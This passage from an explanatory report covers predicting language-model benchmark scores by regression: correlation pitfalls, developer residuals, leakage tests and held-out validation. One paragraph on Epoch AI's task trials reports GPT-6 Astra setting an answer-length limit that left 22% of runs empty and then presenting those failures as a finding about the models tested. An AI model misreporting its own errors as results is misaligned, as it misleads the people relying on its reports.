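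For example, four models with reference and target scores of (20, 40), (20, 50), (30, 40) and (30, 50) have a correlation of exactly zero. Adding a fifth, much stronger model that scores 60 and 80 raises the correlation to 0.91, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.99, because there is so little data. If the table lists the strong model three times, at settings that give the same scores, the correlation rises to 0.95 and the interval narrows to between 0.72 and 0.99, even though the table still covers only five models.

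Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed those that seemed too similar to others, partly by comparing their names, until 591 were left. They got very similar results with looser rules that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models. So in a large and varied collection, near-copies may have little effect on the correlation, though they still make it look more precise than it is.

A model's name doesn't always show that it is a copy of another model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Where a leaderboard publishes answers to individual questions, comparing wrong answers is a good way to find near-copies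 before fitting a line.

Models can also be alike without being copies. Kim and colleagues found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answers if they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also had more wrong answers in common, even after allowing for company and design. Choosing models from several companies therefore reduces the overlap in wrong answers but doesn't remove it.

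### Equal scores, shared skills and shared errors

Two tests can be highly correlated and still give very different scores. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) compared a large and a small meter for measuring how fast people can breathe out. The correlation was 0.94, yet the small meter could read from about 80 litres a minute below the large one to about 76 above it, a range Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for clinical use. Correlation is perfect whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, even if one test's scores are all 20 points higher than the other's or twice as high.

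A strong correlation between a benchmark and a cheaper or shorter replacement does not show that the two are interchangeable. A better check is to subtract one score from the other for each model and look at the average difference and its spread. Models ranked in almost the same order on the rebuilt ImageNet test as on the original, but they scored 11 to 14 points lower on the rebuilt one.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that two tests measure the same skill. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models predict the way groups of people answer surveys and behave in experiments. That is a different task from answering science questions, yet across eight models, scores had a correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.86 with GPQA Diamond. The correlation with OTIS Mock AIME was only 0.48, and Hu and colleagues suggest that simulating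 people depends more on broad knowledge than on narrow problem-solving. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 0.69 to 0.99 for the MMLU-Pro correlation and −0.34 to 0.89 for the OTIS Mock AIME one, so the difference could be partly luck.

Tests of the same skill can also correlate less strongly than tests of different skills. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) compares three forecasting benchmarks. ForecastBench correlated at 0.77 with FutureEval and 0.60 with Prophet Arena, while the other two correlated at 0.86 with each other. The correlation of 0.60 is below Epoch AI's median for benchmarks from different categories. To check what a test measures, psychologists therefore look at whether it correlates more strongly with tests of the same skill than with tests of other skills. In Epoch AI's data this difference is real but small, with a median of 0.79 within categories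 and 0.68 across them.

Total scores also don't show which questions a model gets wrong. Two models that each miss 20 questions out of 100 could miss the same 20 or have no misses in common. In practice, models' errors overlap. When two models in Kim and colleagues' comparison were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Both findings come from comparing answers question by question. A correlation between total scores on two benchmarks cannot show whether one model would catch another's mistakes.

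### Training for one test

Developers sometimes want to know whether work on one benchmark will raise scores on another. The slope doesn't show this, because it describes differences between models. In the example of two benchmarks that share only a time trend, the line has a slope of 0.82. If a developer raised a model's reference score by 10 points by training it on similar questions, the line would predict a gain of about 8 points on the target, but the actual gain would be zero.

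Longer reasoning is a standard way to raise scores on hard science and mathematics tests. In Hu and colleagues' results, it hardly affected scores on their benchmark, even though that benchmark correlates highly with GPQA Diamond. With more reasoning, one version of o4-mini went from 27.8 to 29.0, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 40.8 to 39.5.

A single change to a model can also raise one score and lower another. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, and lowered them on questions where people's answers vary most. Instruction tuning would therefore raise scores on a benchmark made up only of the first kind of question and lower them on one made up only of the second, even if larger models did better on both.

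To find out whether training for one test helps on another, a developer has to change the training of one model, keep everything else the same, and run both tests before and after.

### Prediction without a causal explanation

A regression line can predict well even when nobody knows why the relationship holds. A teacher who knew only the shoe sizes of pupils aged 5 to 11 could predict their spelling marks better than by guessing the average. Feet have no effect on spelling, but older pupils tend to have bigger feet and spell better. The prediction would fail in a class where everyone is the same age, or for a child wearing shoes that are too big.

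For benchmarks, the equivalent condition is that the new model comes from the same mix of dates, sizes and training methods as the panel. This is often close enough to true when the missing score belongs to a model released in the same period as the others in the table. It is less likely when the new model is the first of its kind, or when its developer trained it specifically for the reference benchmark. Tests on models left out of the fit can show how much accuracy is lost.

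Even if the condition holds, the line may not be accurate enough for the decision at hand. Two leading models from the same month differ little in score and release date, so a correlation calculated across models from several years greatly overstates how much the line can help someone choose between them.

Refitting the line to models released within a single year shows how much of the correlation depends on differences in release date. The correlation will usually fall, and the slope helps to identify why. If the only cause is a narrower range of scores, the slope should stay about the same, as in the table, where it is 1 in every row. If the benchmarks share only a time trend, the slope should shrink toward zero. In the invented example, it falls from 0.82 over three years to 0.34 over one.

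A related check uses the whole panel and adds release date to the regression as a second predictor, which the spreadsheet function LINEST can do. In the same example, the slope on the reference score drops to zero and the typical miss falls from 5.4 points to 4.0, so the date alone would have been the better predictor. With real benchmarks, the slope will usually be between zero and its original value. A modest fall in the slope is weak evidence of a common cause, because the slope is imprecise in a small panel and noise in the reference scores flattens it further when their range is narrow.

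## Models and laboratories that sit off the line

If residuals follow a normal distribution, about one model in twenty will lie more than two residual standard deviations from the line by chance. A panel of 34 models should contain one or two of these, so a single outlier is weak evidence of anything beyond chance. A pattern across many residuals is more informative. Plotting the residuals on their own can reveal one if the dots are coloured by developer, then by release date, reasoning effort and model type (for example, reasoning or non-reasoning). If most dots of one colour lie on the same side of zero, those models probably share a trait that shifts their scores off the line.

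### Thirty-four models on two benchmarks

Amin's regression of GPQA Diamond on SWE-bench Verified is a good case to practise on, because the paper lists every model's two scores and its residual. The models come from ten developers and appeared between June 2024 and March 2026. The fitted line is

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4

and the typical residual is 8.2 points. A positive residual means that a model answers science questions better than its coding score suggests. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku lies outside the 95% prediction interval of ±16.2 points, at 26.2 below the line.

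Four developers have at least four models each. The table below combines Amin's results with figures recalculated from the listed scores. The last two columns give the average prediction error, in points, when the regression is fitted without the developer's own models.

| Developer | Models | Above the line | Average residual | Slope within developer | Miss using the line | Miss using the other developers' average GPQA score |
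|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 1 | −9.3 | 0.97 | 12.4 | 14.1 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 8 | +3.4 | 0.55 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Google | 5 | 4 | +2.0 | 1.15 | 7.3 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 3 | +4.2 | 0.23 | 10.6 | 7.2 |

Anthropic's models form the clearest cluster. Seven of the eight fall below the line, compared with six of the 26 models from other developers. If developers made no difference, a split this lopsided would happen about one time in 500. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because any of the ten developers could have shown a pattern and successive Claude models resemble each other.

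Model type explains part of the cluster. Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o1 have almost the same coding score, 40.6% and 41.0%, but their GPQA scores are 41.0% and 78.0%. The o1 model is a reasoning model and Claude 3.5 Haiku is not. Among models below 50% on SWE-bench, the four reasoning models average 6.6 points above the line, while GPT-4o and the two Claude models average 16 points below it. DeepSeek-V2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 are exceptions, since they don't reason at length but still lie 11.2 and 8.0 points above the line. Their entries need checking, because the table lists a higher GPQA score for DeepSeek-V3 (75.9%) than for DeepSeek-R1 (71.5%), the reasoning model built from it. Amin interprets DeepSeek's residuals as a reversal from science to coding, but that interpretation depends heavily on these two entries.

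Reasoning effort also matters. GPT-5.4 appears twice, at its standard and highest settings, and its residual rises from −1.8 to +6.0. Amin attributes the whole 7.8-point shift to extra computation. But both rows have the same SWE-bench score, 77.2%, and if the higher setting also improves coding, the true shift is smaller. The table doesn't list the setting for any other model, so differences in effort could also explain some of the gaps between developers.

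### How far to trust the fit

The data can't support Amin's comparison of slopes between developers. Amin treats each developer's slope as a measure of how well its training turns coding gains into science gains, and notes a fivefold difference between Google and DeepSeek. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 2.26 for Google's slope, which is based on five models, and from −0.05 to 0.51 for DeepSeek's, which is based on four. Leaving out Gemini 2.0 Flash halves Google's slope, from 1.15 to 0.57. That model also lies 12.1 points below the line, which contradicts Amin's description of Google as well above it in every release. Amin's main average for Google, +5.5, excludes Gemini 2.0 Flash.

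The slope of the whole panel is less certain than the paper suggests. Amin gives it as 0.513 ± 0.08 and calls this a 95% confidence interval. The standard error of a slope follows from the correlation and the number of models:

b · √((1/r² − 1)/(n − 2)) = 0.513 × √((1/0.72² − 1)/32) = 0.087

The ±0.08 is therefore about one standard error. The 95% interval is roughly ±0.18, from 0.34 to 0.69. The ±5.2 margin on the intercept is also about one standard error rather than a 95% interval.

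Five models came out after Amin froze the panel, and all five scored within the prediction interval. This was an easy test because the interval is 32 points wide and its upper end is above 100% for all five, so only a GPQA score below about 70 to 75% would have fallen outside it. A guess that ignored the coding scores and used the panel's average GPQA score, 79.7%, plus or minus 16.2 points, would also have passed.

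The size of the misses is better evidence. The line missed the five scores by 2 points on average, while the panel average would have missed by 10. But guessing 87.8% for all five, the average of the 15 panel models above 75% on SWE-bench, would have missed by only 2.6. Among those 15 models, the correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.02, or 0.25 without Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a strong model's coding score hardly helps predict its GPQA score. One of the five, GLM-5.1, adds little to the test because it has the same two scores as GLM-5, which was already in the panel.

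The typical residual is 5.5 points for the 21 models above 65% on SWE-bench and 11.4 points for the other 13, so a single margin of ±16.2 points is too wide for a new leading model and too narrow for a weak one.

Leaving out a whole developer is a harder test. Across the four developers in the table, the line's predictions miss by an average of 9.2 points, compared with 10.5 points when the other developers' average GPQA score is used as the prediction. Using the coding score therefore improves the prediction by only 1.3 points. For DeepSeek it makes the prediction worse, mostly because DeepSeek-V2.5 scores 16.8% on SWE-bench, far below every other model.

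### The dimension left over

A residual from one pair of benchmarks can come from a quirk of either test. Greg Burnham looked for patterns across many benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He used data from the Epoch Capabilities Index, restricted to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. He kept each model's best score across reasoning settings, filled in missing scores with a weighted average from the five most similar models, and ran a principal component analysis.

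The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive and of similar size, as expected of a general factor. Burnham judged the remaining components by comparing them with those found in random data of the same shape. The second was borderline significant, and the others looked like noise.

The second component has these weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
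|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

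A model with a high value on this component is better at long practical tasks, and worse at vision and hard mathematics, than expected from its general level. Burnham named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Burnham's method of filling in missing scores may have strengthened this pattern. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, each estimated score makes the family look more alike. The two extremes also include near-copies, with two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at one end and two of GPT-4o at the other. But Epoch AI's later *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different method. It compares each model's general index with versions built only from software or mathematics benchmarks. In most generations,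 Claude models scored higher on the software index than on the general one. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general index.

These offsets can reverse the order of two models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software version, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Predicting software scores from the general index would have put the two models in the wrong order.

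Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in, so residuals should all be calculated from one version. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same two models general scores of 169 and 166 in *The Epoch Brief*.

### One ability or many

Burnham asks why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores, and describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers fund work on all of these abilities.

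Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, so a regression has limited power to distinguish them. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is stronger evidence, though that training might still carry over to other tasks. A cleaner test would check whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that no developer has trained for, correlate with the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which benchmarks qualify.

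The reason benchmark scores correlate affects how long a fitted line stays useful. If the correlation is deep, a new model should lie near the line whatever its developer worked on. If it is contingent, the line partly reflects how developers have divided their effort so far, and a developer that stopped working on one skill would produce models far from the line.

### Level on the index, apart at work

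The index is built from benchmarks, so it can miss whatever benchmarks leave out. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. The work was graded by hand against the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, which neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met. These two models roughly tie at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch AI's tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

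In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a different result from an earlier round, in which the previous versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. A model's score is the share of a checklist that its work satisfies, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. According to Mantell and Stewart, the models had one attempt at each of 11 tasks in five areas, with about the same background information a new employee would get.

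Eleven single attempts give a noisy average. If the November round kept this design, and a model's score on a task typically varies by 20 points between attempts, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of about 8.5 points. A gap of 17 points would be about twice that, which suggests a real difference but could be partly luck. The choice of tasks also affects the averages. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, and dropping tasks that one model has mastered lowers that model's average.

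Residuals are likely to be larger on work like this. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those needing judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A coding benchmark with automatic marking reveals little about such mistakes.

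### Finding the cause of a large residual

Four causes can each put a model far from the line, and they leave different traces in other scores.

| Cause | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| An error in a score, or a different test set-up | The residual shrinks when someone checks the source or repeats the test |
| More computation at answer time | The residual changes with the effort setting, though the model is the same |
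| Specialized training | The model has similar residuals on other tests of the same skill, including new ones |
| Test questions in the training data | The residual is confined to one benchmark and disappears on fresh questions of the same kind |

Data errors are the easiest explanation to rule out, so they should come first. Five of Amin's models also appear in Epoch AI's comparison of reported and independent GPQA Diamond scores. Two have the same reported score in both tables, and two differ by 2 to 4 points. The fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, has 84.8% in Amin's table, but Meta reported 69.8%. With Meta's figure, its residual changes from +2.4 to −12.7, one of the most extreme in the panel, so small residuals are worth checking as well as large ones. The entry for Claude Sonnet 4.6 should also be checked before looking for other explanations, because its listed GPQA score is 9 points below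 that of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, although its coding score is higher.

A model may also sit off the line because the benchmark is flawed. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, graded one as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

Small residuals on a saturated test such as GPQA Diamond rarely need an explanation, because sampling noise alone can move a score by 2 or 3 points.

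If the scores are right, the next step is finding which benchmark causes the residual. A model below Amin's line could be weak at science or unusually strong at coding, and either could produce the same residual. Predicting several targets from the same reference helps distinguish these explanations. If something raises a model's reference score by d points without improving it at anything else, each residual falls by d times the slope for that target. In the worked example, a reference score inflated by 10 points would lower the coding residual by 10.6 points and the science residual by 5.8. A problem with a single target would change only that target's residual.

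### Testing for leaked questions

Specialized training and leaked test questions are hard to tell apart, because both raise a score that the developer cares about. Dates can help, since questions can't have leaked into a model that was finished before anyone wrote them.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used this fact to check AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition that became public in February 2025. They predicted each model's score from its score on the older test MATH-500:

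logit(AIME 2025) = α + β · logit(MATH-500) + γ · P

P is 1 for a model released after 6 February 2025 and 0 for an earlier one. All the models are newer than MATH-500, so leaks from that benchmark could affect any of them, but leaks from AIME 2025 could affect only the later group. A positive γ means that later models do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predict. If γ were 0.4, a model that would otherwise have scored 50% would score 60%. In a spreadsheet, the test only requires adding P as a second predictor column.

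In a sample of 90 models, restricted to the range of MATH-500 scores that both groups covered, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence of inflated scores, but that modest contamination remains possible.

A significant result would also have been ambiguous. Developers were improving their models' mathematical reasoning during the same period, and if that helped more on competition problems than on MATH-500, γ would be positive without any leaks. Other features of the test could hide a real leak. A model released in March 2025 had probably finished most of its training before the competition, yet it counts in the later group. If later models also saw more leaked MATH-500 questions, their predicted competition scores would be too high and γ too low. Many MATH-500 scores are also close to 100%, where logits are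 noisy.

The test is more convincing when the later group does well on the suspect benchmark but not on a fresh test of the same skill. Mantell and Stewart describe a similar comparison that Epoch AI made with a video game. *Slay the Spire* is almost ten years old, so models' training data includes a great deal about it. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at its hardest setting and 35% at the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out in 2026. This rise alone proves little, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The best human players have estimated win rates of 85% and 95% at the same two settings. In logits, the human win rate rose by 1.2 and GPT-6 Astra's by 1.0. If familiarity with the old game had greatly inflated GPT-6 Astra's first result, its win rate should have risen much less than the humans' did.

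### Giving every model the same preparation

Another approach is to remove differences in preparation before testing. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) used 61 openly available models from six families and 24 benchmarks that come with their own training questions. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, 1,464 copies in all, and then tested each copy on that benchmark. A model that had already been trained on similar questions before its release should lose most of its advantage.

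They used Kendall's τ to measure how well two benchmarks agree. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Without the extra training, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time. With the training, the average τ rose to 0.76 and agreement to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, had one of the largest gains, and its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. After the training, the first principal component accounted for 86% of the variance, and 93% within a single model family.

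For these models, much of the disagreement between benchmarks seems to have come from unequal preparation. This also bears on Burnham's question, because the models' capacity to learn the tasks looks nearly one-dimensional, as in the deep world, while their scores on release also reflect what each developer chose to train on.

The result may not carry over fully to today's leading models. The models tested ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which is wide enough to produce high agreement on almost any test. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks where training behaved oddly, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve, and those benchmarks might have agreed less.

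Outsiders can't usually apply the method to the models in a current panel, because it requires access to the model itself and at least 1,000 training questions per benchmark. GPQA Diamond, for example, has only 198 questions. The prepared scores are useful to someone who plans to train a model further for a particular task, but someone who will use the model as released needs its ordinary score, including any advantage from specialized training.

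## Testing the fit on models it has not seen

Least squares fits the line to the panel's own scores, so R² on the panel overstates how well the line will predict a new model's score. In the worked example, the coding line's predictions for the ten models are off by 3.9 points on average. A fairer test is to remove one model, fit the line to the other nine, predict its score, and repeat this for all ten. The average error then rises to 4.8 points.

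R² for predictions like these is

1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average of the models used in the fit)

R² on models left out of the fit is 0.84, compared with 0.87 on the fitted data. Unlike R² on the fitted data, it can be negative, which means that guessing the average score would have been more accurate than using the regression.

The overstatement is small here because fitting a line means estimating only two numbers. It grows when someone tries many reference benchmarks and keeps the best. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the best single predictor of each of 132 benchmarks, using pairs with as few as five models in common, and the median correlation with the best predictor was 0.97. With that correlation, a line's typical miss should be about a quarter of the miss from guessing the average. But when they hid scores and predicted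 them by combining lines of this kind, the median miss was 4.7 points, nearly half of the 10.0 points from guessing the average. Part of the shortfall arose because hiding scores also removed some of the best predictors. Chance explains some of it too, since pairs with few models in common can have high correlations by luck. For example, a test of office work and a test of web searching had a correlation of 0.99 but only five models in common.

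*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) gives an extreme example from a version of the same data with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. If the correlations estimated from the training models had been exact, five selected benchmarks would have predicted the other scores with an R² of 0.756, but on held-out models the R² was −0.085. With 5,452 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, the two figures were 0.921 and 0.920. A fit to a few dozen models with many missing scores therefore needs a held-out test much more than a fit to thousands of models with complete scores.

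### Three ways to hold models out

Removing models at random is the easiest test to pass, because it usually leaves close relatives of the missing model in the panel, such as other sizes of the same release. In a small panel, models can be removed one at a time, as above. With a larger panel, dividing the models into five or ten groups and predicting each group from a line fitted to the rest is quicker. *ModelLens*, a 2026 paper on recommending models for a task, points out that a random split tests a method only within the population it was trained on, so it cannot show how well the method handles a new family.

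A harder test is to leave out all of one developer's models at once, and to repeat this for each developer. In this test, Amin's regression beat the other developers' average by only 1.3 points. Smola also found that predictions were usually worse for model families absent from the training data.

The most severe of the three tests fits the line only to models released up to a chosen date, then uses it to predict the scores of later models. Later models are usually stronger and sometimes trained in new ways, and predicting their scores is what most people want the line for.

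The worked example shows how much the choice of test can matter. Suppose the ten models were released in alphabetical order, and we fit the science line only to models A to G. Models H, I and J, which we left out, scored 90, 94 and 95.

| Method | H | I | J | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of A to G | 84.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 8.6 |
| Straight line, raw scores | 95.7 | 99.9 | 103.2 | 6.6 |
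| Copy the score of G | 92 | 92 | 92 | 2.3 |
| Straight line, logits | 92.1 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 1.0 |

When we remove one model at a time, the raw line misses these three models by only 2.0 points on average, because stronger or similar models remain in the fit and keep its predictions lower. When we remove all three at once, the raw line is too steep near the ceiling. Removing models at random can hide this fault. The table uses invented scores, so it doesn't show that the logit fit always predicts better.

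Every choice about the fit has to come before the test. Someone who tests a fit on raw scores and a fit on logits against models H, I and J, then keeps the better one, has used those models to choose the fit and needs newer models for a fair test. The same is true of someone who uses H, I and J to choose the reference benchmark or decide which outliers to drop.

### What the line has to beat

Whether a 5-point prediction error is good depends on how much the target scores vary. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, held out one family of models at a time and predicted each of its models' scores as the average score of the remaining models. These predictions missed by 23.4 points on a mathematics test, 13.1 on medical questions and 4.9 on translation. A regression line with a 5-point error would therefore be excellent for the mathematics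 test but no better than guessing the average for translation. Any report of a line's error should also give the error from guessing the average.

The old models' average is too easy to beat in a test by date, because new models tend to score higher than old ones. Smola notes that R² measured against that average partly rewards a method for following this general rise. In the table above, the raw science line has an R² of 0.43 measured against the average of A to G, but −8.6 measured against the average of H, I and J. The negative value shows that the line is no use for predicting how the three new models differ from each other, although their average couldn't have served as a forecast, because nobody knows it in advance.

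A better baseline is the target score of the most similar earlier model, either the one with the closest reference score or, for a new version of an existing model, its predecessor. In the table, copying G's score gives a much smaller error than the raw line. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested a related method, which averages the scores of up to ten models with the most similar results on other benchmarks. Its median error was 9.4% of the true score, compared with 15.6% for the benchmark average and 7.8% for their best method that predicted every score. Averaging similar models therefore achieved about four-fifths of the best method's improvement over the benchmark average.

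Release date is another simple baseline. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, asked Claude to estimate the accuracy of AI systems from their names and some public facts. On eight benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, its estimates ranked the systems little better than their release dates did, unless Claude also saw sample questions.

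Testing a language model as the predictor takes extra care, because it may have memorized the held-out scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict a missing score. Its median error was 3.5 points when it was given the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points without them.

### Hiding half of the known scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran the broadest test of benchmark prediction on leading models, using their table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They hid about half of each model's known scores, predicted them from the rest of the table, and repeated this with different random choices to get about 20,000 predictions for each method. They tried all 84 combinations of seven score transformations and twelve prediction methods.

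One method, BenchReg, combines several of the single-reference lines described in earlier sections. For each target benchmark, it finds up to seven other benchmarks that predict it well, fits a separate line for each, and averages the predictions, weighted by each line's R². If one line predicts 60 with an R² of 0.9 and another predicts 70 with an R² of 0.6, the combined prediction is (0.9 × 60 + 0.6 × 70) / 1.5 = 64. BenchReg skips pairs of benchmarks with fewer than five models in common. It uses separate lines instead of a single regression on all seven predictors because most pairs share too few models, often between 5 and 12, to estimate seven slopes together.

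The other leading method is matrix completion, which fills in the whole table at once. It first converts percentages to logits and puts every benchmark on the same scale, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The prediction for model m on benchmark b is then

overall average + model m's offset + benchmark b's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets record how far the model and the benchmark lie above or below the overall average. The numbers u₁ and u₂ describe the model, and v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark. The method starts with random values for these numbers. It holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and fits the models' numbers by regression, then holds the models' numbers fixed and fits the benchmarks' numbers. It repeats both steps until the predictions barely change. A small penalty keeps the numbers from becoming extreme.

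With logits, matrix completion and BenchReg were about equally accurate, with median errors of 4.63 and 4.66 points. But BenchReg predicted only 84% of the hidden scores, because the rest had no usable predictor. Scores with so little related data are probably harder to predict, so BenchReg's error would likely be higher if it predicted every hidden score. Someone who needs one missing score and has a reference benchmark with few missing scores loses little accuracy by using linear regression. Matrix completion is more useful for filling a whole table.

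Using logits instead of raw scores reduced the median error of matrix completion only slightly, from 8.3% to 7.8% of the true score. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the transformation matters mainly near the floor and ceiling, and for predictions beyond the panel's range.

Half the misses were larger than the median of 4.6 points. The prediction intervals with 90% coverage were about 27 points wide, typically 13 or 14 points either side of the prediction. The predictions ranked 92.1% of model pairs correctly when the true scores were at least 5 points apart, and 83.8% across all pairs without ties. Some of these pairs had one score that was already known, which made them easier to rank.

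An update in August 2026 gave similar results. With 129 models and 253 benchmarks, matrix completion had a median error of 4.43 points.

### Two factors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos call the table "effectively rank-2", meaning that two numbers per model capture most of the predictable variation. When they varied the number of factors in a simpler version of matrix completion, two factors gave the lowest error on hidden scores. In logits, two was still best when they removed the newest 17 models and predicted each from the older models and two-thirds of its own scores. In raw scores, one, two and three factors performed about equally well.

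They also extracted blocks of the table with no missing scores. In a block of 42 models and four benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90.4% of the variance and two accounted for 97.6%. In a block of six models and 13 benchmarks, the figures were 89.6% and 95.9%, but this is weak evidence because six models can differ from their average in at most five independent directions. The test on hidden scores is more convincing, since an unnecessary factor tends to make predictions worse.

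The first factor tracks general capability, and all 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on it. The second has coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web searching at the other. Four of the five models at the coding end are Claude models, a pattern similar to the one Burnham found in Epoch AI's data.

Other collections have more factors. Smola needed two components to explain 90% of the variance in MMLU subject scores, but eight to explain as much in a table pooled from nine leaderboards. The number depends on how varied the benchmarks are and on whether the goal is to describe the known scores or to predict hidden ones.

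### Predicting models from earlier ones

In the tests above, other scores from the same model and scores from newer models remained in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested 27 models by release date, from DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) to GPT-5.1 (November 2025). For each one, the table contained only earlier models (23 to 59 of them) plus one, five or ten of the new model's own scores, drawn at random. They repeated the draw ten times.

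| Known scores | Median error, all 27 models | Average for the three models with the most scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 4.7 |

The middle column makes the larger sets look more accurate than they are, because it counts each known score as a prediction with zero error. The typical model in this test has 34 scores. With ten known, the median of all 34 errors falls at about the 30th percentile of the errors on the 24 predicted scores. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores, so with ten known, the median is the smallest of the other eleven errors. This helps explain why its error appears to fall from 5.7 points with five known scores to 0.5 with ten.

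The right-hand column averages the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have 79, 67 and 65 scores, so ten zeros affect their medians much less. Going from one known score to five still nearly halves the error, but going from five to ten lowers it by only about a sixth, compared with almost half in the middle column.

The 9.20-point figure for one known score is also weak evidence about a well-chosen reference benchmark, because the known score was drawn at random and could come from a saturated test or one with few other results. The choice can matter. In Smola's results for text-embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, the best single benchmark predicted the others with an R² of 0.66, compared with 0.50 for a random one. For MMLU subjects, the figures were 0.86 and 0.75. But on a version of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, no selection method was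 significantly better than a random choice, whether it chose one benchmark or up to 15. The table had too few models and too many gaps to show which benchmarks were the best predictors.

Smola's results on that table look much worse than Zeng and Papailiopoulos's, but Smola tests a harder task and uses a less forgiving measure. Smola predicts a held-out model's results using only its scores on the selected benchmarks, and some of those are often missing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hide half of a model's scores, which leaves at least seven to predict from. Smola's measure, R², squares the errors, so a few very large misses can make it negative even when the median miss is small.

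### Choosing which scores to measure

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for a small set of benchmarks that would predict the rest. They added one benchmark at a time, always the one that lowered the overall error most. GPQA Diamond came first and Humanity's Last Exam second, followed by Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Predictions from these five scores had a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the coding test Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026 had a median error of 4.55 points.

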